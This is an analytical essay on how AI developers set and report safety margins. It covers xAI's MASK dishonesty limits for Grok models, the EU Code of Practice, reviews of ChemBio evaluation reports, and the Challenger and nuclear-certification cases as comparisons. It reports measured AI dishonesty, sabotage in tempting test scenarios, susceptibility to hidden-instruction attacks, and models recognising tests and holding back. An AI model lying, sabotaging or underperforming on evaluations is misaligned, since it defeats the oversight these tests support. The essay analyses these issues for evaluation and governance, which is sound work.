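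The results for Grok 4.20 are better evidence that xAI set its limit on the wrong measure, or at least on too few measures. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the dishonesty rate is down to 27%, possibly because the model follows instructions better. xAI also thinks better instruction-following made the model more vulnerable to operators who encourage misuse. When tested with such operators, it misbehaved 32% of the time, compared with 16% for Grok 4. Attackers who hid instructions in the material an agent was working on succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4, though these two figures are comparable only if xAI ran both tests the same way. Only dishonesty had a limit, so an approver who checked only the limits would have seen the margin more than triple and missed that the other results got much worse.

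Some results improved along with honesty. In simulated scenarios designed to tempt the model into sabotage, Grok 4.20 acted against xAI 4% of the time, compared with 12% for Grok 4. This test measures behavior much closer to loss of control than MASK does, and xAI could have set a limit on it.

### Tuning to the test

Once a release depends on a published score, a developer has a reason to improve the score whether or not the model becomes safer. Improving it can be easy. When xAI added a few sentences telling Grok 4 Fast to answer truthfully, the model's dishonesty rate fell from 47% to 21% with reasoning and from 63% to 54% without. The 26-point drop with reasoning is more than 16 times the standard error, so a prompt's wording can affect the score far more than chance does.

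xAI reported these lower rates but did not use them as the headline result, because the prompt it deployed had no such instruction. (Elsewhere in the card it writes that it did implement this mitigation, which is hard to reconcile.) A company determined to beat the test would have added the instruction and published 21%. In 2025, at least, xAI does not seem to have been tuning hard to its own limit. The rates drifted up towards 50%, which looks more like a company that saw no need to do better than the limit required.

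Later cards describe more training against deception, including in environments built to provoke it. If those environments resemble MASK, the MASK score will improve faster than the model's honesty in other situations. An approver could check for this by asking for results on questions the training team has never seen.

The changes to the test itself had a larger effect on what readers can conclude. xAI used a "modified version" of MASK for Grok 4.20 without explaining the modification. For Grok 4.5 it switched to MASK-Rectified, which no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously role-playing. This correction is sensible and addresses part of the LessWrong post's objection. But xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives only the new result, 0.67%, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall from 27% came from a more honest model rather than more lenient scoring.

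The old limit would be of little use on the new scale. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports a rate of 1.90%, nearly three times the previous model's. That rate would be far below a limit of 50% but only just below a limit of 2%.

### From numbers to judgement

In December 2025, xAI (2025) revised the framework to comply with a California law and kept both limits. It removed both from the version that took effect on 30 June 2026. In that version, xAI (2026) promises to accept a risk only after "incorporating a margin of security", and to base the final decision on an overall judgement of the evidence. The policy refers to thresholds and risk tiers but gives no values for them. The 2025 versions did not mention a margin, but readers could calculate one from them.

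xAI now calls the dishonesty rate a release indicator "rather than a pass/fail result". It also writes that Grok 4.6 is below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge, so its approvers may have numbers that the public does not.

There are good reasons to prefer judgement to a fixed limit. A fixed limit leads to opposite decisions for scores of 49% and 51%, and it still applies after people discover that the test counts role-play as lying. Approvers who weighed all the evidence together could have noticed that Grok 4.20 was more honest but easier to misuse. However, they could also have approved Grok Code Fast 1 without leaving any record that it had failed a test.

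The main merit of the 2025 limits was that outsiders could check whether a model met them. MASK is a public benchmark and xAI sells access to its models, so a sceptic could rerun the test instead of relying on the company's figures. Outsiders cannot do this for Google's alert thresholds or for the OpenAI standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed. Publishing the limit also made it possible for critics to object that one half is an arbitrary number.

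xAI could have fixed the problem with Grok 4.1 without giving up the number, by requiring the score to be two standard errors below the limit. With 1,000 questions, that means 46.8% or less. Grok 4 would have passed easily. Grok 4.1 with reasoning would have failed, and xAI would have had to make the model more honest, or measure it on many more questions, before releasing it.

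## The European rule that margins be written down, and what public reports contain

xAI could have left room for error below its dishonesty limit, but its own policy did not make it do so. A European code that xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all signed does ask for such room. A developer that follows the code builds a safety margin into its decision that a model's risk is acceptable, and gives the regulator details of that margin. The public gets much less. Outside reviewers who studied the reports that companies publish found that they seldom explain how the test results led to the verdict.

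### The Code and its signatories

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models, because of what it calls systemic risk. This is risk that comes from the models' capabilities and could significantly affect the European market, for example by endangering public health or security. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duties are broad, so the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, appointed thirteen independent experts to turn them into specific steps. In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025), Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out the steps on safety and security.

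Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission, the Code adds no duties to those in the Act, but a company that follows it can show more simply that it complies with the Act. A company that does not sign must show compliance by other means. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

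The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet met every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines. It can also request information, demand access to a model or have a company recall one, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models already on the market in August 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

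### What the margin has to allow for

A signatory first defines tiers of increasing danger for each risk. Samwald and colleagues require tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what a model can do. At least one must be a tier the model has not reached.

That last condition should matter to OpenAI, which has no cybersecurity tier above the one GPT-6 Astra has reached. If OpenAI offers Astra in Europe under the Code, it needs to add one.

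The signatory then decides whether each risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". Measure 4.1 of the Code says that the margin must be appropriate for the risk and must take into account possible limitations, changes and uncertainties in:

- the sources of risk, for example if a model becomes more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment, for example if testers did not draw out the model's full ability, or if similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past;
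- the safeguards, for example if people get around them or switch them off.

The first two items correspond to the growth *G* and the measurement uncertainty *U* in the earlier formula. The third item matters most when a model has already crossed a tier and the company relies on safeguards to keep the risk acceptable.

Past accuracy is the most practical item on the list because a company can calculate it from its own records. Suppose a filter lets through 1% of dangerous requests in tests, and the company accepts up to 5%. If its earlier filters let through three times as many after release as in testing, the company should expect 3% this time, which is acceptable. If they let through six times as many, it should expect 6% and hold the model back until it has a better filter.

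The Code does not set a size for the margin. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether a company achieves this through common best practice or something more advanced. A company may also express its risk estimate in words, such as "moderate", so the margin it must have and explain doesn't need to be a number.

Under Measure 4.2, the distance to the limit matters before a model crosses it. A signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if the risks are acceptable. If it can reasonably foresee that they will soon stop being acceptable, it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. Under Google's own policy, by contrast, the risk counts as acceptable until a model reaches a critical level.

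The Code also requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate a model, with a few exceptions. A company that searches early and finds nobody qualified may go ahead without them, but it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. METR had 10 with Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic may have relied on other evaluators to meet this commitment, but METR's having half the suggested time is a reason to allow for a larger error.

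### A second margin for comparisons

A company can skip the outside evaluation and need not publish a summary of its report if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must know of nothing else that would materially raise the risk. The company must allow for measurement error here too, with "a sufficiently wide safety margin".

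This margin is easier to calculate, because both models take the same tests. Suppose the reference model scores 60% on 400 questions and the new one scores 58%. If chance affects the two scores independently, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 400 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 400) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The new model scored 2 points lower, but it could plausibly be 5 points better. A company that wanted a margin of two standard errors would need the new model to score about 53% or less. Few companies release a new flagship that scores lower than the last one, so the exemption should mostly help smaller models.

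Anthropic made a similar argument when it rated Claude Opus 5 by comparing it with Claude Fable 5. To meet the Code's test for an exemption, Anthropic would also have to state how wrong that comparison could be.

### A forecast of the next tier

Signatories also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They include this estimate in their framework, the document that describes how they manage risk. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on forecasts made with competitors. Signatories have to state their assumptions and uncertainties.

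OpenAI had treated a model as High in cybersecurity since February 2026, so the Code called for an estimate of when one of its models would reach the next tier, Critical. Such an estimate is a safety margin measured in time. The governance framework OpenAI published in May, which it describes as the public summary of its European one, contains no such estimate. Three months later, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The full framework may have included an estimate, in which case the AI Office could check how accurate it was.

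A forecast like this can go out of date quickly. Signatories must keep their frameworks current, but they only have to reassess them every 12 months unless something prompts an earlier review. If models' time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year. Each model's report partly makes up for this, because it must describe how the signatory expects to develop the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ.

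### What the AI Office sees

Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it writes a Model Report for the AI Office. Measure 7.2 of the Code requires the report to give a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, "including details of the safety margins incorporated". The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold and describe how the signatory decided to proceed.

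A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if it sends an interim report straight away. The interim report has to include the reasons for proceeding, so the company cannot put off explaining its margin.

| | What the AI Office receives | What the company has to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Details, as part of the justification | Nothing specific |
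| Test results | All relevant results, with methods of elicitation and, where applicable, human scores for comparison | A high-level description |
| Examples | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test | Nothing specific |
| Forecast of the next tier | The full estimate, in the framework | A summary of the framework |
| Permitted removals | Only what national security law requires | Anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |

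Even the summaries in the last column are compulsory only as far as they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

People inside the company, not the AI Office, approve releases. The Office may not receive the report until the day the model goes on sale, so its influence comes from what it might do afterwards. Samwald and colleagues call a report or framework "confirmed" once it has the approvals the company's own procedures require, which suggests that somebody senior will have seen the margin. But a company could have one committee approve the Model Report while its chief executive approves the release from a two-page summary.

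For European purposes, OpenAI has given oversight of systemic risk to the board of its Irish subsidiary. That board is separate from the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive, who handle releases under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the Irish directors receive or whether they can stop a release.

### How the companies have worded it

The published policies mostly repeat the duty without showing how the company carries it out. OpenAI, Google and xAI all say they use a margin, but none gives its size. Google's warning levels are at least a method for creating a margin. When Anthropic signed the Code, it said its European framework would build on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which for most dangers has no fixed threshold from which to measure a margin.

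The companies have a fair excuse for not publishing a number, because a multiple-choice test and a staff survey need different margins and one figure for both would be meaningless. They could still publish a method. For example, a company could promise to take the top of the 95% interval, add the largest gain it has seen from better elicitation, add the growth it expects before the next test, and compare the total with the tier. Readers could then check whether the company had followed its method, even if the figures differed from model to model. METR did something close to this in its forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

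CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". That seems right for the Model Report. Whether it is also right for the margin depends on how much detail the AI Office demands, which the public cannot see. Two companies could both call their margins "appropriate" in their public frameworks while one sends the AI Office a calculation and the other sends a paragraph of general assurances.

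American state law requires less. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that it was the first state law to make large AI developers publish details of how they try to prevent public safety risks. Developers must describe the thresholds they use and publish a report when they release a new frontier model, but they do not have to state a safety margin or commission an audit. Anthropic supported the law partly because it leaves developers free to choose how to implement their safety measures. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

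### A standard for reporting tests

Since the public does not see the Model Reports, outsiders have to judge developers by their system cards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what system cards should contain. It covers benchmark tests of whether a model can help with chemical and biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each.

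Several criteria correspond to parts of a safety margin. A report should state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the testers chose those scores before running the test. It should give the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty, and describe the elicitation in detail. It should also say what evidence would have changed the conclusion and what the developer expects from models in the near future. The report should include how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed notably.

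McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a good answer for the first of these. An imaginary developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skills. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has them and would lead to more testing. Readers can learn from this what the threshold is, why the developer chose it and how the developer would respond to a score on either side of it.

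The standard measures only the quality of reporting. A developer could get full marks for a clear account of a poor test, and the team warns against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

### Three reports against the standard

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to reports from the spring of 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately and settled their differences with the third author. They sent the results to the companies for comment before finishing.

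Of the 23 criteria in the tally, 16 were met at least in part by one or more reports, eight of them in full, and seven were met by none. The accounts of individual tests met fewer criteria than the reports did combined. OpenAI's account of one laboratory-protocol test met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, at least in part. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19.

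Anthropic did best on thresholds because it published one for each benchmark. OpenAI sets its indicative thresholds in advance but did not share them in the report. None of the three companies explained what combination of results would have led it to a more serious verdict. Reed and colleagues would like developers to publicly register such a combination beforehand. They accept that it need not be binding, since developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole.

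The companies reported uncertainty inconsistently. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work. Google gave confidence intervals for it but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no intervals, and a reader needs both. Google's own chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the reviewers added expert scores to Google's six tests, the model was ahead of the experts on three and plausibly level with them on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

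Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example question. With so few questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of almost 9 points, so the true figure could be 17 points higher, which could use up a large safety margin.

The format of a test can hide a model's progress. On a virology test designed by SecureBio, OpenAI asked for one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later ran the harder version, in which a model has to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. An approver who saw only OpenAI's figures would have thought that o3 was no closer to the threshold than o1.

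The sample is small and old, and the reviewers say that reasonable people could score some items differently. All three reports also came out before the AI Act's duties for these models began, so they show what companies published voluntarily. The reviewers have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time. Anthropic's 2026 results on AI research support this impression, though Google's unpublished alert thresholds do not. Anthropic's results list many scores beside the limits they had to stay under.

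### Whether the conclusions follow

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, examined much the same reports and concluded that the results mostly did not support the companies' verdicts on biological weapons and cyberattacks.

His best example is o3. The model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and OpenAI said the fourth was close to saturation. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices but had not reached the High threshold. A model above or below that threshold could have produced these results, and OpenAI did not explain why it placed o3 below it. OpenAI's argument on cyberattacks had the same gap. It said its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges, although its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them. It did not say what score would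 have been enough.

Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic gave thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests the verdict depended on. Anthropic also repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. This does not show that Sonnet 4 was safe, especially since Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was over the threshold.

He also gives some of the few public figures on how much elicitation can affect scores. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that Google also uses, Anthropic measured 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for the next. METR had got 0.51 from the older version. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable, but if they are even roughly comparable, better elicitation raised the score ten times as much as the new model did. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on an AI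 research test and later recalculated the result as about 0.72, after allowing the model several attempts. Under the Code, companies should consider the accuracy of similar assessments when they set a margin, and on this record an allowance of a few points would be far too small.

Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked the examples of weak elicitation because the public information does not allow a systematic comparison. These examples show that large errors happen, but not how common they are. His broader claim, that reported capabilities are substantially weaker than the true ones overall, may be right but needs more evidence. His complaint about missing explanations is easier to verify, since anyone can check the reports. He also doubts that test results affect companies' decisions much. If he is right, better reports would help outsiders more than approvers.

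### Later reviews and the case for auditors

Later work has found similar gaps in other kinds of evidence. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) sorts published safety claims into five types and lists what a reader needs in order to check each type. For example, checking a comparison between a model and its base model requires the system that scored the model's answers during training, which developers almost never release. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that assessments of whether models have harmful goals are less reliable than system cards and risk reports make them appear, partly because models probably recognise the tests.

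Outside evaluators also leave out information. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether an evaluator found no problems because there were none or because the company gave them too little access.

Outsiders usually don't check the thresholds themselves either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI only 25% for outside validation of its risk models, because the company's own advisory group approves the threat models behind its thresholds. Measuring the distance to a threshold precisely is of little use if the threshold is in the wrong place. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that third parties rigorously assess the leading companies' safety and security practices, which could include how they set their thresholds.

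### What developers can reasonably withhold

Developers have reasons to keep some details private. A sample question about a weapon could help someone build one. A full account of the prompts and tools that drew out a dangerous ability could help an attacker repeat the result and be worth money to a competitor. Once a test is public, later models may be trained on the answers. The Code allows developers to remove material from public summaries to protect security or commercial secrets.

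These reasons are strong for weapons questions and elicitation methods, but weak for the number of questions, the confidence interval and the number of runs, which would not help anyone build a weapon. A threshold score is in between. It may reveal a little about what the company thinks a weapon-maker needs, but Anthropic has published many such scores.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show an independent body the details that do need protection and print that body's statement in the report. A developer that does this loses no points under their standard. Reed and colleagues add that a company can publish one example question with the pathogen's name blacked out, as OpenAI did in 2024.

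The AI Office could be such a body, since signatories already send it their margins and test results with almost no redactions. It could confirm, for example, that a company had calculated a margin and that the model was outside it, without revealing the test. The Code does not ask it to make such statements.

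## Two cases outside AI: the Challenger launch and nuclear weapons certification

Outsiders rarely see what an AI company's approvers read before a release. Two older cases are better documented. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, investigators published many of the charts used in the decision to launch and questioned the people who had made it. The US nuclear weapons laboratories keep their results secret, but they have publicly described how they calculate a margin and compare it with its uncertainty.

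### A safety factor of three

Challenger broke up within 73 seconds of lift-off, killing all seven people aboard, according to *The Challenger Accident*, part of a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) traced the accident to a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters.

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments, under Marshall's supervision. Each joint between segments had two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, to keep burning gas from escaping. A layer of putty shielded the rings from the heat, but gas sometimes got through holes in the putty and ate into a ring, damage that engineers called erosion. Gas could also get past the primary ring before it sealed, which they called blow-by.

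When O-ring erosion appeared on a flight in February 1984, Thiokol and Marshall calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring. A laboratory test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches still held pressure. NASA accepted this as a reason to keep flying. Officials later described the margin as much larger than these figures showed.

| Occasion | Loss a ring could survive | Loss used for comparison | Ratio |
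|---|---|---|---|
| Flight review, March 1984 | 0.095 inches | 0.090 inches, the calculated maximum | 1.06 |
| Testimony after the accident | 0.125 inches | 0.053 inches, the worst seen in this type of joint | 2.4 |
| Argument for launching Challenger | The ring's full radius | A third of the radius, seen on an earlier flight | 3 |

Most of the improvement came from comparing the ring's tolerance with the worst damage so far instead of the worst damage expected. But past flights were a poor guide to the worst case. In April 1985, a primary ring in a different joint, at the booster's nozzle, lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum and more than the 0.125 inches in the table. The calculation covered only rings that had sealed, and this ring never had.

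The physicist Richard Feynman objected to applying the idea of a safety factor to the eroded O-rings in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. Engineers may design a bridge to carry three times its expected load, to allow for extra weight or flaws in the material. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor left, because the design allowed for no cracks. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either, so erosion meant that something was happening that the engineers did not understand.

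Feynman also found that the erosion formula was only a curve fitted to scattered data. Some measurements were twice as high as the curve, so a ring could plausibly lose twice the predicted amount. If the same uncertainty applied to the 1984 calculation, the margin *M* was 0.005 inches and the uncertainty *U* was 0.090 inches, so *M*/*U* was about 0.06.

The standard for the shuttle's main engines slipped in a similar way. Under the usual aviation rule, sample engines had to run for twice the permitted time without failing, and a cracked turbine blade counted as a failure. NASA instead let some blades run for 1,375 seconds at full-power equivalent, which was when it had found the earliest cracks. Officials then argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman accepted that cracks might grow slowly enough for this to be safe, but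 NASA didn't know that they always would.

### What the flight reviews left out

NASA certified each flight in four steps. The contractor vouched for its own hardware. Marshall's project managers then reviewed it, followed by the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, and finally the head of space flight in Washington, Jesse Moore. The higher levels received less information about the O-rings.

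In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), colder than on any earlier flight, and four joints had problems. Thiokol concluded that low temperature made blow-by more likely. Marshall's managers received this warning in an 18-page briefing. The version that reached the top-level review was a single chart that described the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature.

After the 0.171-inch loss, Lawrence Mulloy, the manager of the booster project at Marshall, placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, a formal hold that someone has to resolve or waive before each flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's. Aldrich and Moore did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Staff had also mistakenly marked the problem as closed in the tracking system, so it did not come up in Challenger's review. The Presidential Commission found no mention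 of the O-ring problems in several inches of paperwork for the flight.

Feynman reports that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January, with temperatures in the twenties Fahrenheit forecast for the next morning, Thiokol's engineers asked for a telephone conference with NASA. About 30 people took part. The charts survive, but the account of what people said comes from notes and memory because NASA did not record such calls, as Mulloy told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986).

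Thiokol presented about 14 charts, some handwritten. Engineer Roger Boisjoly argued that cold rubber O-rings would be stiffer and take longer to seal the joint. As pressure in the booster rose, the joint would open slightly, and the secondary ring might then fail to seal too. On an earlier flight, launched at 53°F, a long arc of the grease between two rings had turned black with soot. Thiokol had also compressed O-rings on a test bench and measured how well they sprang back. At 100°F a ring kept contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

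NASA's participants pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also experienced blow-by. They asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. He knew only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, closed the presentation by recommending against a launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

The recommendation was easy to attack because 53°F was the coldest temperature NASA had tried, and nobody had shown that the rings failed below it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that NASA might have to wait until April for warm enough weather. He also cited two tests at 30°F in which an O-ring had worked, though in a test device rather than a real joint. NASA officials later said that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according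 to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

The managers compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which were spread between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. Including the flights without damage makes the relationship between temperature and damage clearer, as the Presidential Commission later showed.

| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with heat damage or blow-by in these joints |
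|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If damage were unrelated to temperature, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because the cutoff was chosen after seeing the results. Even so, a chart of all 24 flights would have given Boisjoly some of the numbers NASA wanted. It could not have shown how the rings would behave at 31°F, the commission's figure for Challenger's launch, because the coldest earlier flight was 22 degrees warmer.

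Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, argued instead from the booster's qualification range, which he understood to be 40°F to 90°F. He could see why NASA disputed the 53°F limit, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this was absurd, because so much propellant would barely cool in one night, however cold the joints became.

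### How the burden of proof moved

Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, George Hardy, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision.

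Lund later told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening it had to prove that it wasn't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. This reversal meant that the missing evidence about cold O-rings counted in favour of a launch instead of against it.

Thiokol came back with a recommendation to launch. It admitted that the cold was a concern but called the data inconclusive. The managers had agreed on two reassurances, that a ring could withstand three times the worst erosion so far and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. The first did not address Boisjoly's worry about how long a ring would take to seal, because it covered only how much erosion a ring could withstand. He also doubted that the secondary ring would work in the cold, and since 1982 NASA had warned in its own list of critical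 parts that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint opened.

### What the approvers heard

Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the argument about the O-rings. He testified that Thiokol and Marshall had resolved it, and that it was a matter for his own level because it broke no launch rule and needed no waiver. Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard before dawn that some Thiokol staff had been worried but that everyone now agreed. He did not pass this on because he was outside the reporting chain.

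Aldrich and Moore testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known about them. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the launch would have gone ahead if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

They did hear about another danger, the ice that covered much of the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, feared that pieces might hit the vehicle, and its managers in California had decided that it was unsafe to launch. But at the morning meeting, their representative told NASA only that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich took this to mean a small extra risk that nobody could quantify. The ice did not cause the accident. The commission agreed with Aldrich that Rockwell's words were hard to read as a recommendation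 against launching, but it criticised NASA for once again seeming to expect a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe.

"Cannot assure" is close to the "cannot rule out" that AI developers use. At Anthropic and OpenAI, "cannot rule out" usually leads to stricter treatment because a written rule requires it. NASA had no such rule for Rockwell's wording, so its effect depended on how Aldrich interpreted it.

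### Certifying weapons without exploding them

The United States last conducted a nuclear explosive test in 1992, but its weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, must still judge every year whether ageing warheads would work. They rely on computer simulations, records of more than a thousand earlier tests, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and inspections of warheads taken from the stockpile. In the early 2000s they began to organise this evidence with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU, which is where the ratio *M*/*U* comes from.

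The laboratories divide a weapon's operation into stages and look for where it could fail. In a modern warhead, conventional explosives compress a core of plutonium, which starts a nuclear explosion called the primary. Energy from the primary sets off a larger explosion, the secondary. The secondary fails if the primary releases too little energy, so *M* for this stage is the energy the primary is expected to release minus the minimum the secondary needs.

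Both of those numbers are uncertain, so *U* has to cover the threshold as well as the weapon. Suppose, with invented figures, that the secondary needs 10 units of energy, give or take 1, and the primary should deliver 14, give or take 1.5. The margin is 4. If both errors could be at their worst together, *U* is 2.5 and the ratio is 1.6. If the errors are independent, an analyst can combine them as

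√(1² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.8

and the ratio rises to 2.2. The weapon is the same in both cases, so anyone who receives the ratio also needs to know how the laboratory added up the errors.

Staff repeat the calculation for each critical stage. A high ratio at one stage can't make up for a low one at another, because the weapon fails if any of them fails. When a ratio is too low, the laboratory can run experiments to reduce *U*, or it can increase *M*, for example by replacing the primary's boost gas more often.

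The ratios feed into an annual assessment, in which each laboratory's director tells the secretaries of energy and defence whether the weapons are safe and reliable and whether an explosive test is needed to settle any doubt. The commander of the US nuclear forces sends a separate assessment. By law, the laboratories must also have teams of experts challenge the findings, and the two secretaries must forward the reports to the president unchanged, along with any comments they have. Thiokol's engineers had no such channel for reporting to Aldrich or Moore. The nuclear assessments are classified, so the public can't see how much the ratios influence the directors' conclusions.

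The National Research Council, which advises the US government, endorsed QMU as a sound framework in its *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology* (2009) and wanted the laboratories to use it more widely. It was less satisfied with their estimates of *U*, because the simulations represented some of the physics only crudely and the laboratories lacked the computing power to be sure that finer calculations would give the same answers. The laboratories also paid too little attention to experiments that could check the simulations. They applied the method in different ways and relied heavily on expert judgement, which the council wanted them to document better.

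The council also worried about ways a weapon could fail that nobody had thought of. A ratio covers only the failure it describes, so a weapon could have comfortable ratios at every listed stage and still fail for an unlisted reason. Thiokol's factor of three was similarly limited, because it covered erosion but not slow sealing.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A warhead has a specification for the temperatures, shocks and storage times it must withstand. The laboratories also know a good deal about how it fails, because some past tests fell short of expectations. They can therefore put *T* and *x* on the same physical scale. An AI developer whose threshold is "significant help to a novice" has no comparable unit, and no record of disasters to show where the threshold lies.

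AI safety margins are also subject to two sources of error that O-rings and warheads don't have. An attacker who fails with one prompt will try another, and may combine the model with tools that did not exist when the developer tested it. A model may also recognise a test and hold back, whereas a warhead behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. Because these errors depend on what people and models do, the spread of past measurements is a poor guide to their size.

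Challenger is the closer parallel, because NASA, like AI developers, was operating outside its experience with a poor model of the danger. Feynman noted that American aviation regulators were considering whether to let engines run after a crack had started, but only with known models, a known range of experience and thoroughly tested materials. The shuttle's main engine met none of those conditions, and neither do tests of whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon. A ratio of 2 on such a test therefore deserves much less confidence than the same ratio for a well-understood machine part.
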